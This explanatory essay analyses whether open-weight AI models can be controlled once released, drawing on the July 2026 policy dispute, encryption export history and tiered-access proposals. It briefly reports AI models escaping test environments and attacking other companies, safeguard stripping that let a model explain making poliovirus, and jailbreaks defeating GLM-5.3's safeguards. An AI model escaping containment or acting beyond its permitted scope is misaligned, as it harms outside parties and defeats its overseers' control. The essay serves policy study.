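# Can the spread of open-weight AI models be controlled? The "catching rainwater" objection

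## Open-weight models and the objection to restricting them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. During training, computers repeatedly adjust them to improve the model's answers. Afterwards they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the finished weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

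Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large open-weight models can be. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, of which 104 billion are used to process any one piece of text. Moonshot quantises the weights, meaning it stores each one with fewer bits to save memory, in this case about four. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so it fits on a single consumer hard drive. Running the model efficiently takes far more equipment. Moonshot, writing as Kimi (2026), recommends linked groups of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres.

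People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and many attach conditions. Moonshot's licence, for instance, requires any company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.

Meta helped popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to them with its R1 model in early 2025, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* recounted. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models, but they keep their most capable ones on their own servers. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A small laboratory can adapt one to a minority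 language without paying to train a model from scratch, and outside researchers can examine the weights for faults.

### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Users send text to those servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and get back the model's answer, but they never receive the weights. Users of an open-weight model can download the weights and run the model on their own computer or rented cloud account, without sending requests to the developer.

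A developer that hosts its model therefore receives every request and can monitor use, looking for accounts whose questions together amount to preparation for an attack. It can also limit use by blocking requests on some subjects or by letting only approved customers make them. For example, when Moonshot compared K3 with its rivals on an in-house test of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, a "cyber guard" on OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten.

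A host can also revoke access. Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, bans accounts caught using them for industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company admits that this works imperfectly. It can often identify such accounts only after they have extracted a great deal, and the people behind them spread the work over large numbers of fake accounts, according to the marketing trade outlet PPC Land (2026). A fair comparison with open weights has to allow for the misuse that gets past a host's controls.

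A host's remaining powers are to correct the model and to withdraw it. When a host finds a flaw in a safeguard (anything that makes a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks), it can fix the flaw for every user from their next request. A publisher of weights can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one still works. A host can withdraw a model by switching it off, while a publisher can only take down the download page. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can also remove the copies they store. Bengio and colleagues consider such removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has saved the file can keep it and post it elsewhere.

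Developers offer different levels of access to their models. Some let nobody outside the company use a model, some sell answers through an API, and some let customers fine-tune a model (train it a little further on their own data) while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the public release of the weights as the important dividing line. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, cut off users, watch for misuse or shut the system down.

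Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a hosted model only, and for eleven days the company had all the control that a host has. It published the weights on 27 July. That same day, Willison found seven providers selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's price. Each company that runs a copy can monitor or refuse its own customers, but a customer refused by one company can go to another, and a buyer with enough chips can run the model without any of them. Moonshot's licence gives it a legal claim against the larger sellers, but it has no technical means of cutting them off.

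### The objection

The objection to restricting open-weight models is that it cannot work, because trying to stop them from spreading is like trying to catch the rain. A government or a company may catch some of it, but so much gets through that the effort hardly matters. The comparison has no known author, and "catching rainwater" is a label for an argument that people make in many forms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. The security specialist Schneier (2026) used a related image in the title of *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay about two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

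A person can believe that an open-weight model is dangerous and still object that a rule against it would achieve nothing. Another person can think a restriction would work but oppose it because open models do more good than harm. Assessing the objection therefore requires evidence about how models spread and what slows their spread, rather than evidence about their benefits or dangers.

The objection conflates two ways that models spread, copying and independent development. The seven providers that offered K3 on the day of its release didn't need to do any research, because they were all running copies of the same file. In independent development, a second team trains a new model that can do the same things as the first. For example, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks (standard tests of ability) in January 2025, although OpenAI had never published o1's weights. Theft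 is an unlikely explanation for such cases, since as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

Independent development also seems to be getting faster in at least one field that matters for security. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking skill between open-weight and closed models shrank during 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter *Import AI*. He named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the open models that had come closest (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Distillation falls somewhere between copying and independent development, because the second team needs the stronger model's answers but not its weights.

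Different controls affect copying and independent development. A developer that keeps its weights private prevents copying, barring theft, but does not stop a rival from training an equal model. Limits on chip sales may slow the rival, but they do not remove existing copies. The rain comparison describes copying after release quite closely, since the copies are many, they cost little to make, and nobody knows where they all are. It fits independent development much less well, because few organisations have the money, chips and staff to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), and governments know who most of them are.

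An objection to every kind of restriction therefore works only if copies cannot be controlled once the weights are public and other developers soon publish equally capable models. If only the first were true, a government could still achieve something by acting before release.

### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became a public quarrel in the second half of July 2026. Moonshot launched K3 through its own apps and API on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The company reported that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models in the comparison. American companies were already turning to Chinese open-weight models because they cost less, and K3 was close to the best models that American laboratories sold.

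On 20 July Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), reported that US officials were once more considering limits on Chinese models. Its unnamed sources described four plans from the year before:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence.
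- Two security offices considered a public advisory that would have discouraged companies from using the models.
- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that relied on its powers over domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four plans. The plans would have made the models harder or riskier for American businesses to use, but would not have removed copies from anyone's computer. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, blamed the renewed interest on the leading closed laboratories, which he accused of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

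Pressure on Moonshot grew over the next few days. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. At about the same time, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. By 23 July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of a distillation attack, which uses large volumes of unauthorised or deceptive queries to copy a rival's capabilities. Bessent responded within hours by raising the prospect of sanctions and Entity List designations, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

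Also on 23 July, four days before K3's weights came out, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that they judged K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. While Washington was thinking about limits, Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

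The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with organising the letter, whereas Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. OpenAI signed only days after its warnings in Washington, although a spokesperson had insisted at the time that Chinese progress was no argument against openness and had asked for a national framework for testing models. Microsoft, which handled enquiries about the letter, eventually counted more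 than 270 companies and organisations as signatories.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that this led Sacks and others to accuse the company of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a company statement that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Instead of a ban, he asked for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

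The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, drawing on New York Times reporting, said that the administration had considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for now after the technology industry resisted. In early August, Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described an unpublished White House framework for cooperation with developers before they release a model. Its drafters had included an explicit assurance that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Whether American companies could keep using Chinese models was still being negotiated.

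### The questions that decide the matter

The two camps of July 2026 both accepted the objection's premise. The letter's signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, and Amodei wrote that nobody can withdraw published weights. The camps drew quite different conclusions from this, and their disagreement is largely about questions that evidence can answer.

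Some of these concern copies that already exist. A model as large as K3 needs data-centre chips to run well, so many of its users will depend on a cloud company or another host, and a government might still be able to block or monitor some of that use. Developers may also be able to build safeguards into the weights that survive a determined user's attempts to remove them. A downloaded copy would then stay reasonably safe even without a host monitoring it.

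Holding a model back achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable one within weeks. If the delay is a year, hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers may be able to use it to prepare. A rule would also have to separate the few dangerous models from the many harmless ones, either by the computing power used to train them or by tests before release, and either method could misclassify models. Amodei himself objected that a ban on Chinese models would bind legitimate American businesses, while most of the people likely to misuse the models are outside that group.

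## The case that restriction cannot work

Set out as an argument, the rainwater objection has five steps:

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards built into them.
3. If one developer withholds a model, other developers will soon match it.
4. No government has authority over all of those developers, or over everyone who downloads their models.
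5. A restriction therefore burdens people who obey the law and stops nobody else.

In July 2026, both camps accepted that nobody can recall published weights. Removing safeguards takes more work for some models than for others, but the Georgetown technology-policy lecturer MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that for some it takes only minutes. Those who say restriction cannot work use their claims about rival developers and the limits of government to rule out the one remaining option, acting before release.

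### How its supporters put it

The AI reporter Tony Peng wrote that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy quoted the passage to argue against it. Peng's argument applies only to weights that a developer has already published.

Schneier's argument against restriction would hold even if models could not be copied. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company switched the model off for everyone. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, Schneier argued that the order would not help because the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, not from any particular model. He assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Fable and open models less than a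 year behind.

Much of Schneier's argument concerns the harness, the ordinary software around a model that passes it tasks and gives it tools such as web search. A harness can also divide a job among several models and combine their answers. Programmers can improve a harness without a data centre, so limits on chip sales do little to slow that work. According to Schneier, one group combined several cheaper models and matched Fable's performance within days of its release. If he is right, a government that withholds the best model may not keep people from getting similar capabilities, because they can assemble something similar from parts that are already public.

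The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, drew the same conclusion from an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave access to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their software first. The institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results within weeks from older open-weight models. Aisle likened its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". The Japanese developer Sakana AI then reported that Fugu, a system that also coordinates several models, performed as well as Mythos and Fable. The institute concluded that Anthropic had controlled access to one model while the capability spread outside the group.

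These results probably overstate how fast the capability spread. Vidoc and Aisle searched the same codebases as Mythos, so they had good reason to think there was something to find. Schneier himself wrote that Aisle had replicated Anthropic's "few verifiable" cybersecurity capabilities, which is little evidence about the capabilities outsiders couldn't check. A better harness can also improve the stronger model, which may reopen the gap between it and weaker models.

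Distillation gives rivals another shortcut, and it can be repeated. One company trains a model on a closed model's answers and publishes the weights. Others can then train on the published model's answers without an account that the original developer could close. The first step is evidently feasible. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Truth on the Market recounted. Distilled models usually lose some ability, however. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, describes them as cheaper to run but a bit less capable, and those losses could accumulate with repeated distillation.

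Kimi K3 became the standard example of the limits of national law. Five weeks before its launch, Anthropic proposed letting the US government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted David Sacks's comments on K3 as a reply to that proposal. On this reading, America would be creating approval requirements while Chinese developers bypassed them. Axios added that US regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases.

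The Chinese government can restrict open-weight releases by Chinese developers, and it may decide to. Cheung and Wang (2026) reported in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing was converging on a system of tiers. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. But Graham Webster argued in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. If both China and the United States required reviews, their rules would cover most of the companies now training frontier models, though developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would still be free to publish.

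The last step, about who bears the burden, comes mostly from companies that build on open models. A coalition of 200 smaller technology firms told the administration in July that restricting open-weight models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American startups, according to The Week's *AI*. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure startup Particle, said that regulation would be "great for Anthropic", because companies like Doshi's would have to buy from it. These firms have money at stake, as Anthropic does on the other side. Their complaint about cost is easy to believe, but they know much less about whether a restriction would stop proliferation, so the coalition's claim that it wouldn't needs separate evidence.

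### The unstated premise

If copies leak, rivals catch up and some governments refuse to cooperate, any restriction will be incomplete. Concluding that restriction is pointless requires a further assumption, which supporters of the objection rarely state, that a control achieves nothing unless it stops nearly everyone.

Schneier relies on this premise in his July essay on the OpenAI break-out. He lists limits on who may use a model, export controls on models and chips, blocked queries, mandatory kill switches and a pause in research, and calls them "all futile". His reasons are that most of these controls apply only nationally, that most do not affect models people run on their own machines, and that none accounts for the pace of development worldwide. The first two reasons do not cover every control, and even a control that works only in one country or only on hosted models still affects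 a great many users. Such a control is futile only if the remaining users can do all the harm by themselves.

Whether restriction can work depends on how harm grows with the number of people who hold a dangerous model. If *n* people each attempt an attack independently, and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives that chance for some invented values.

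| People attempting an attack | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |

Stopping half of the attackers removes a good part of the risk when success is unlikely. But if 100 attackers each have a 10% chance of success, stopping half of them barely changes the chance that somebody succeeds, and even stopping 90 leaves that chance at 65%. The unstated premise is therefore close to true for a harm such as an engineered pandemic, where one success could be as bad as several, provided that the model makes success likely. It is false for fraud or ordinary hacking, where the damage adds up across many attacks. In the same example, stopping half of the attackers would cut the expected number of successful attacks from ten to five.

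The calculation treats all attackers alike, but a supporter of the objection can fairly say that real controls stop casual users rather than a random half of attackers, because determined and skilled people find a way round. This is the idea behind the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. But skilled attackers also need the model least, since they can already do much of the work themselves. Schneier wrote that Fable stood out mainly because it required less expertise from its user, which put abilities that experienced developers already had within everyone's reach. If the new danger comes from people who previously lacked the skill, a control that stops only unskilled people still stops many of those the model has made dangerous. R Street asked whether gating a model controls the capability or only "who can use it easily". In that case, the distinction matters less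 than the institute supposed, because controlling ease of use could itself be very useful.

One can accept nearly all of the objection's factual claims and still reject its conclusion. Brundage compares AI to a liquid that leaks from badly made containers, much like the rain comparison. He expects dangerous capabilities to spread beyond the few companies that now guard them, and he urges society to prepare for that. He also thinks some containment deserves rigorous effort, above all protecting the weights of frontier models from theft and tampering. He uses viscosity to describe how some parts of AI spread more slowly than others, with chips spreading much more slowly than ideas about algorithms. Someone who stole the weights of OpenAI's o1 would still need a great deal of hardware to serve it at OpenAI's scale.

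Even Schneier allows that a ban could briefly delay the problem, and that the delay "might be useful" if societies used it to agree on what to do. He expects that they won't, because no institution could bind every country and company. That is a reasonable judgement about politics, but it is different from claiming that restrictions have no effect.

MacCarthy attacks the unstated premise by pointing out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse material even though some people break each of those laws. He credits gun bans with greatly improving public safety but gives no figures. Australia, a frequent example, banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns in 1996 and bought back about 650,000 weapons. Gun deaths fell afterwards, but they had already been falling, and researchers still disagree about how much the law contributed.

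The gun comparison shows that an incomplete law can be worth having, but it does not carry over well to weights that are already public. Each gun that the police seize or a government buys back leaves one fewer in circulation. Australia could reduce its stock of guns, whereas deleting a million copies of a model would achieve little if one person kept a copy and posted it again. As manufactured objects, guns are much more like the chips that run models than the models themselves. MacCarthy's stronger, practical point is that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies.

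### Encryption exports in the 1990s

The US government spent much of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Its rules treated such software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book. The export rules were more lenient towards books, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

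The history of PGP strongly supports the objection. Once the file was public, neither the law nor the threat of prosecution could undo its release, and the people who wanted it could get it.

Unlike Zimmermann, Netscape had products to sell. It was developing SSL, which browsers and websites used to encrypt their traffic, and had to weaken the versions it distributed outside the United States. The rules allowed keys of at most 512 bits for RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, as Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explained. The government considered keys of that length strong enough for everyday use and weak enough for its own agencies to break. It moved the rules to the Commerce Department in 1996 and loosened them for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, according to a timeline in *The legacy of export grade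 cryptography*.

Many programmers left the weak "export-grade" encryption methods in their software long after that. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which exploited them. A browser opens a secure connection by sending the website a list of the encryption methods it supports. An attacker between the two could alter this message to request export-grade RSA. A server that still supported it would reply with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted even though they had never requested it. The attacker could then factor the key and read the traffic.

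Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of websites with trusted certificates were open to the attack. The affected browsers included Safari and the Android browser. LWN noted that one vulnerable site belonged to the National Security Agency, which had helped impose the weak keys.

Another attack, Logjam, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that an attacker needed about a week of computing for each prime number that servers used, and could then break an individual connection in less than a minute. Browsers could do little about it because an export-grade exchange looked the same as an ordinary one. Threatpost counted three such attacks within 364 days of March 2015. The last, DROWN, came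 to light in 2016, about sixteen years after the government relaxed its rules.

The export controls on software partly worked, although the episode is often taken to show that such controls fail. Netscape complied, and foreign customers received encryption that American agencies could break, which was the purpose of the rules. Even an incomplete law affected the many people who used ordinary commercial products. But it also imposed a heavy burden, much of it on people who had done nothing wrong, including Americans. On this evidence, the objection is right that restrictions burden innocent people but wrong that they have no other effect.

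Controls on physical goods also have mixed results. Truth on the Market cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on the "China Rule", a 2007 US export control. Chinese imports of the listed goods fell in the short term, but the affected firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Such a control can delay a competitor, but it can also encourage that competitor to innovate.

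Encryption software and model weights both spread by copying, but they differ in what people need to produce or use them. Cryptographers had published the mathematics of RSA in the 1970s, and one competent programmer could turn it into a working program for an ordinary computer. A frontier model needs data-centre chips for training and, in K3's case, for running efficiently too. A government that wanted to slow the spread of such models would therefore have large, expensive equipment to watch, which the officials who pursued PGP did not have.

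Restricting models also does different harm from restricting encryption. Encryption mainly protects its users, so weak encryption left them exposed. Withholding a dangerous model creates no new vulnerabilities in anyone's software, though Schneier argues that it may leave existing ones unrepaired. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company could not get help from the leading American models because their developers had restricted cybersecurity work, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead.

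### Films, music and child abuse material

Attempts to control digital copies of music and films go back further. Napster, a service that let people swap songs over the internet, started in 1999 and shut down in 2001 after record companies won in court. Its users moved to other services, several of which had no central server that a court could order closed. Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only approved players could read them, but in 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption.

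DeCSS is a good parallel for the removal of safeguards from a downloaded model. Breaking the DVD encryption took skill, but only one group had to do it, and everyone else could use the program or download decrypted films. Similarly, one skilled person can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered weights for people who could not have done the work themselves. Estimates of how hard a safeguard is to remove should account for this, because most users of the altered model don't have to remove it themselves.

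Copyright law still kept pirated films out of shops and cinemas and off large companies' products, and it gave businesses a reason to build legal services. Apple opened its music store in 2003 and Spotify launched in 2008, and many people who had copied songs began paying for them or listening to advertisements. MacCarthy can fairly count copyright as a law that reduced a harm without ending it. The law was probably only part of the reason people switched, since the new services were also more convenient than piracy.

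That success would be hard to repeat with dangerous models. A cheap legal copy of a film serves a would-be pirate just as well as an illegal one, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs a model that does not refuse, and no law-abiding company will sell one. Piracy also does its damage through many small losses, so halving the copying roughly halves the loss, while the gravest harms from AI might need only one user. Models are easier to control in one respect, because a pirated film plays on any laptop, but someone with a copy of K3 must still find the chips to run it.

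MacCarthy compares restricting open-weight models to banning child abuse material. Offenders still share the material, but almost nobody wants to repeal the ban, and each image that a host removes spares a victim some further harm. The ban also burdens honest people very little, because the material has no legitimate use. Open-weight models have many legitimate uses, so the comparison supports banning seriously dangerous models but gives little support to a general ban. MacCarthy proposes the narrower ban, on models that have failed a safety assessment. He also points out that the United States and China already cooperate against child abuse networks, so their rivalry does not rule out joint action where their interests clearly coincide.

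### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the closest precedent, because it concerned the weights of a language model. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it published a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released a medium version in May and one with 774 million parameters in August (OpenAI, *GPT-2*, 2019). Between releases, it studied possible misuse with outside partners and drew up a legal agreement for sharing models with them.

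Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan, 23, and Vanya Cohen, 24, two graduate students at Brown University, worked with two colleagues to release the weights of their own version of the withheld model, which was the same size. They observed in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. They put the cost of training theirs at about $50,000, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, and wanted to show that such work did not require a rich laboratory. They also argued that others were replicating the model anyway and that large language models were the best tools for countering machine-written text.

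The replication took six months from OpenAI's first announcement and came more than two months before OpenAI released the full model in November. OpenAI had unintentionally helped its imitators by describing the model's design and publishing smaller versions. A student at the Technical University of Munich had also replicated GPT-2 and chose not to publish the result. This made no difference in the end, because when several teams can build the same model, it becomes public as soon as one of them releases it.

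By November other organisations had released larger models too, but OpenAI kept to its schedule. *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company wanted to give the field a complete test case of a staged release. The plan had kept the full model out of circulation for about half a year. During that time researchers could study the smaller versions, and a team at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the text. The delay was incomplete, like the laws that MacCarthy cites, but it allowed some preparation. How much harm it prevented is hard to say. GPT-2 turned out to be too weak to do much damage, so the episode could not test whether a six-month delay protects anyone from a dangerous model.

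Cost also weakens the comparison. Training a leading model now costs several thousand times as much as the Brown replication did, far more than two students could afford, though well-funded companies still can. Brundage takes DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 as evidence that a team often needs to know only that something is possible and roughly how to approach it. But there are fewer potential imitators than in 2019, and those that remain are companies that need thousands of advanced chips. A government can try to limit the supply of those chips or negotiate with the governments that oversee the companies, whereas OpenAI had no such option against anyone with $50,000 to spend on computing.

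## The case for stopping dangerous models before release

If nobody can recall published weights, a model can be fully controlled only before release. Some people conclude that governments should act then, while the developer still holds the only copy. Supporters of the rainwater objection treat the same premise as a reason to give up on restriction.

Supporters of stopping dangerous models before release argue that a developer who wrongly withholds a safe model can publish it later, but one who publishes a dangerous model can never take it back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. They work for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the company that publishes the GLM models.

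A simple calculation shows when to delay a release for more testing. Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being dangerous, and *m* more months of testing would settle whether it is. Releasing a dangerous model would do net harm *H*, while each month without a safe one deprives the public of a benefit *b*. Waiting is better when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*bm*. If the chance of danger is 1% and the harm equals 1,000 months of benefit, waiting up to about ten months is justified. But *H* includes only the harm this release adds, so if an equally capable model is already public, *H* is close to zero and waiting achieves very little.

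Weights can also spread faster than governments can respond. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. The centre, a Brussels think tank, concluded that rules have to be in place before a dangerous model appears. Anthropic's Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. He adds that testing should settle whether attackers have this advantage.

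### MacCarthy's proposal

MacCarthy set out his plan in August 2026, after the Trump administration apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews. He opposes banning open models as a class, but he wants the government to test open and closed models alike. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from the same tests.

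The usual objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy himself reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a company that hosts a model can detect harmful fine-tuning and close the account, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

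A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards before testing a model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American developer Thinking Machines did this before releasing its Inkling models. The company fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge of weapons and their hacking skills. These versions gave no more dangerous help than open models already available, so the company released Inkling. Four outside organisations also tested the models.

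Next, MacCarthy would ban any model that fails, since otherwise a developer could ignore the result. He would enforce the ban through download sites and cloud companies. He accepts that some copies would go underground, but expects ordinary companies and users to find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards and other dark-web goods. Criminals still buy stolen credit cards, so the ban would do more to stop casual misuse than organised crime.

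The plan combines two different controls. If an American developer's model fails, the ban keeps the weights private, which the argument from irreversibility supports. If a foreign developer has already published the weights, the ban can only make copies harder to get and use where American law applies. MacCarthy concedes that companies and customers abroad are the real enforcement problem, and he looks to cooperation with China to solve it. He would also require models to pass the tests before entering the American market, which would give Beijing a reason to negotiate.

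### Tiers of access

A ban on models that fail a test allows only two outcomes, release or no release. Several proposals add intermediate options, so that most models stay open and developers withhold only the most dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) made an early case for this. Toh and Jain's MAIAM followed in September 2026, and the framework by Tse and colleagues followed in November.

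| Proposal | Anyone may download | Restricted access | No public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Most models | Downloads for vetted researchers, or use in a sandbox that keeps the weights hidden | Models too dangerous for any form of open release |
| Toh and Jain | Tier 1, small models for learning, and some of tier 2 | The more capable part of tier 2, for research and business, with identified users | Tier 3, models at or near the frontier, for vetted organisations only |
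| Tse and colleagues | Green zone | Yellow zone, with staged release or hosted access | Red zone, with release suspended |

Özcan and colleagues propose moving a model to a more open tier when there is evidence that it is safe. A developer might present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim about the model with test results. Better ways of tracing copies could later justify opening a model that is too risky to open today. The proposal leaves numerical thresholds to government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Its tier for vetted downloads is modelled on UK Biobank, which gives medical data only to approved researchers. The LLaMA leak suggests that this tier is fragile, because one dishonest or careless recipient can leak the weights. Letting people use the model in a sandbox is safer because the weights never leave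 it.

Toh and Jain give a formal rule. An independent body rates a system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max{*T*(*C*), *T*(*A*), *T*(*D*), *T*(*S*)}

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. Levels 3 and 4 make a tier 3 rating more likely, even if the system's other abilities are moderate. Calling a powerful model educational cannot lower its tier. If a developer has not shown that a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or a provisional place in the tier above.

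The autonomy rating is hard to apply to open weights. Users can take a model that only answers prompts, connect it to tools, and let it work unattended, so evaluators would have to rate both the model as released and what people could build from its weights.

Tse and colleagues make the danger threshold depend on conditions outside the model. They consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what a well-equipped team could make it do after fine-tuning, then compare the risk with society's ability to withstand the harm. Because anyone can download and alter an open model, they would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A model could be too dangerous to publish while hospitals run unpatched software, but acceptable once they have patched it. An acceptable model can also become too dangerous, but if evaluators place it in the red zone after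 publication, the only option left is to strengthen defences.

Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model before Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

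A month later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre had also found GLM-5.3 exceptionally capable at hacking for an open-weight model. Z.ai saw the danger before release, but it alone decided, after two weeks, that the model was safe enough.

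### Loss of control

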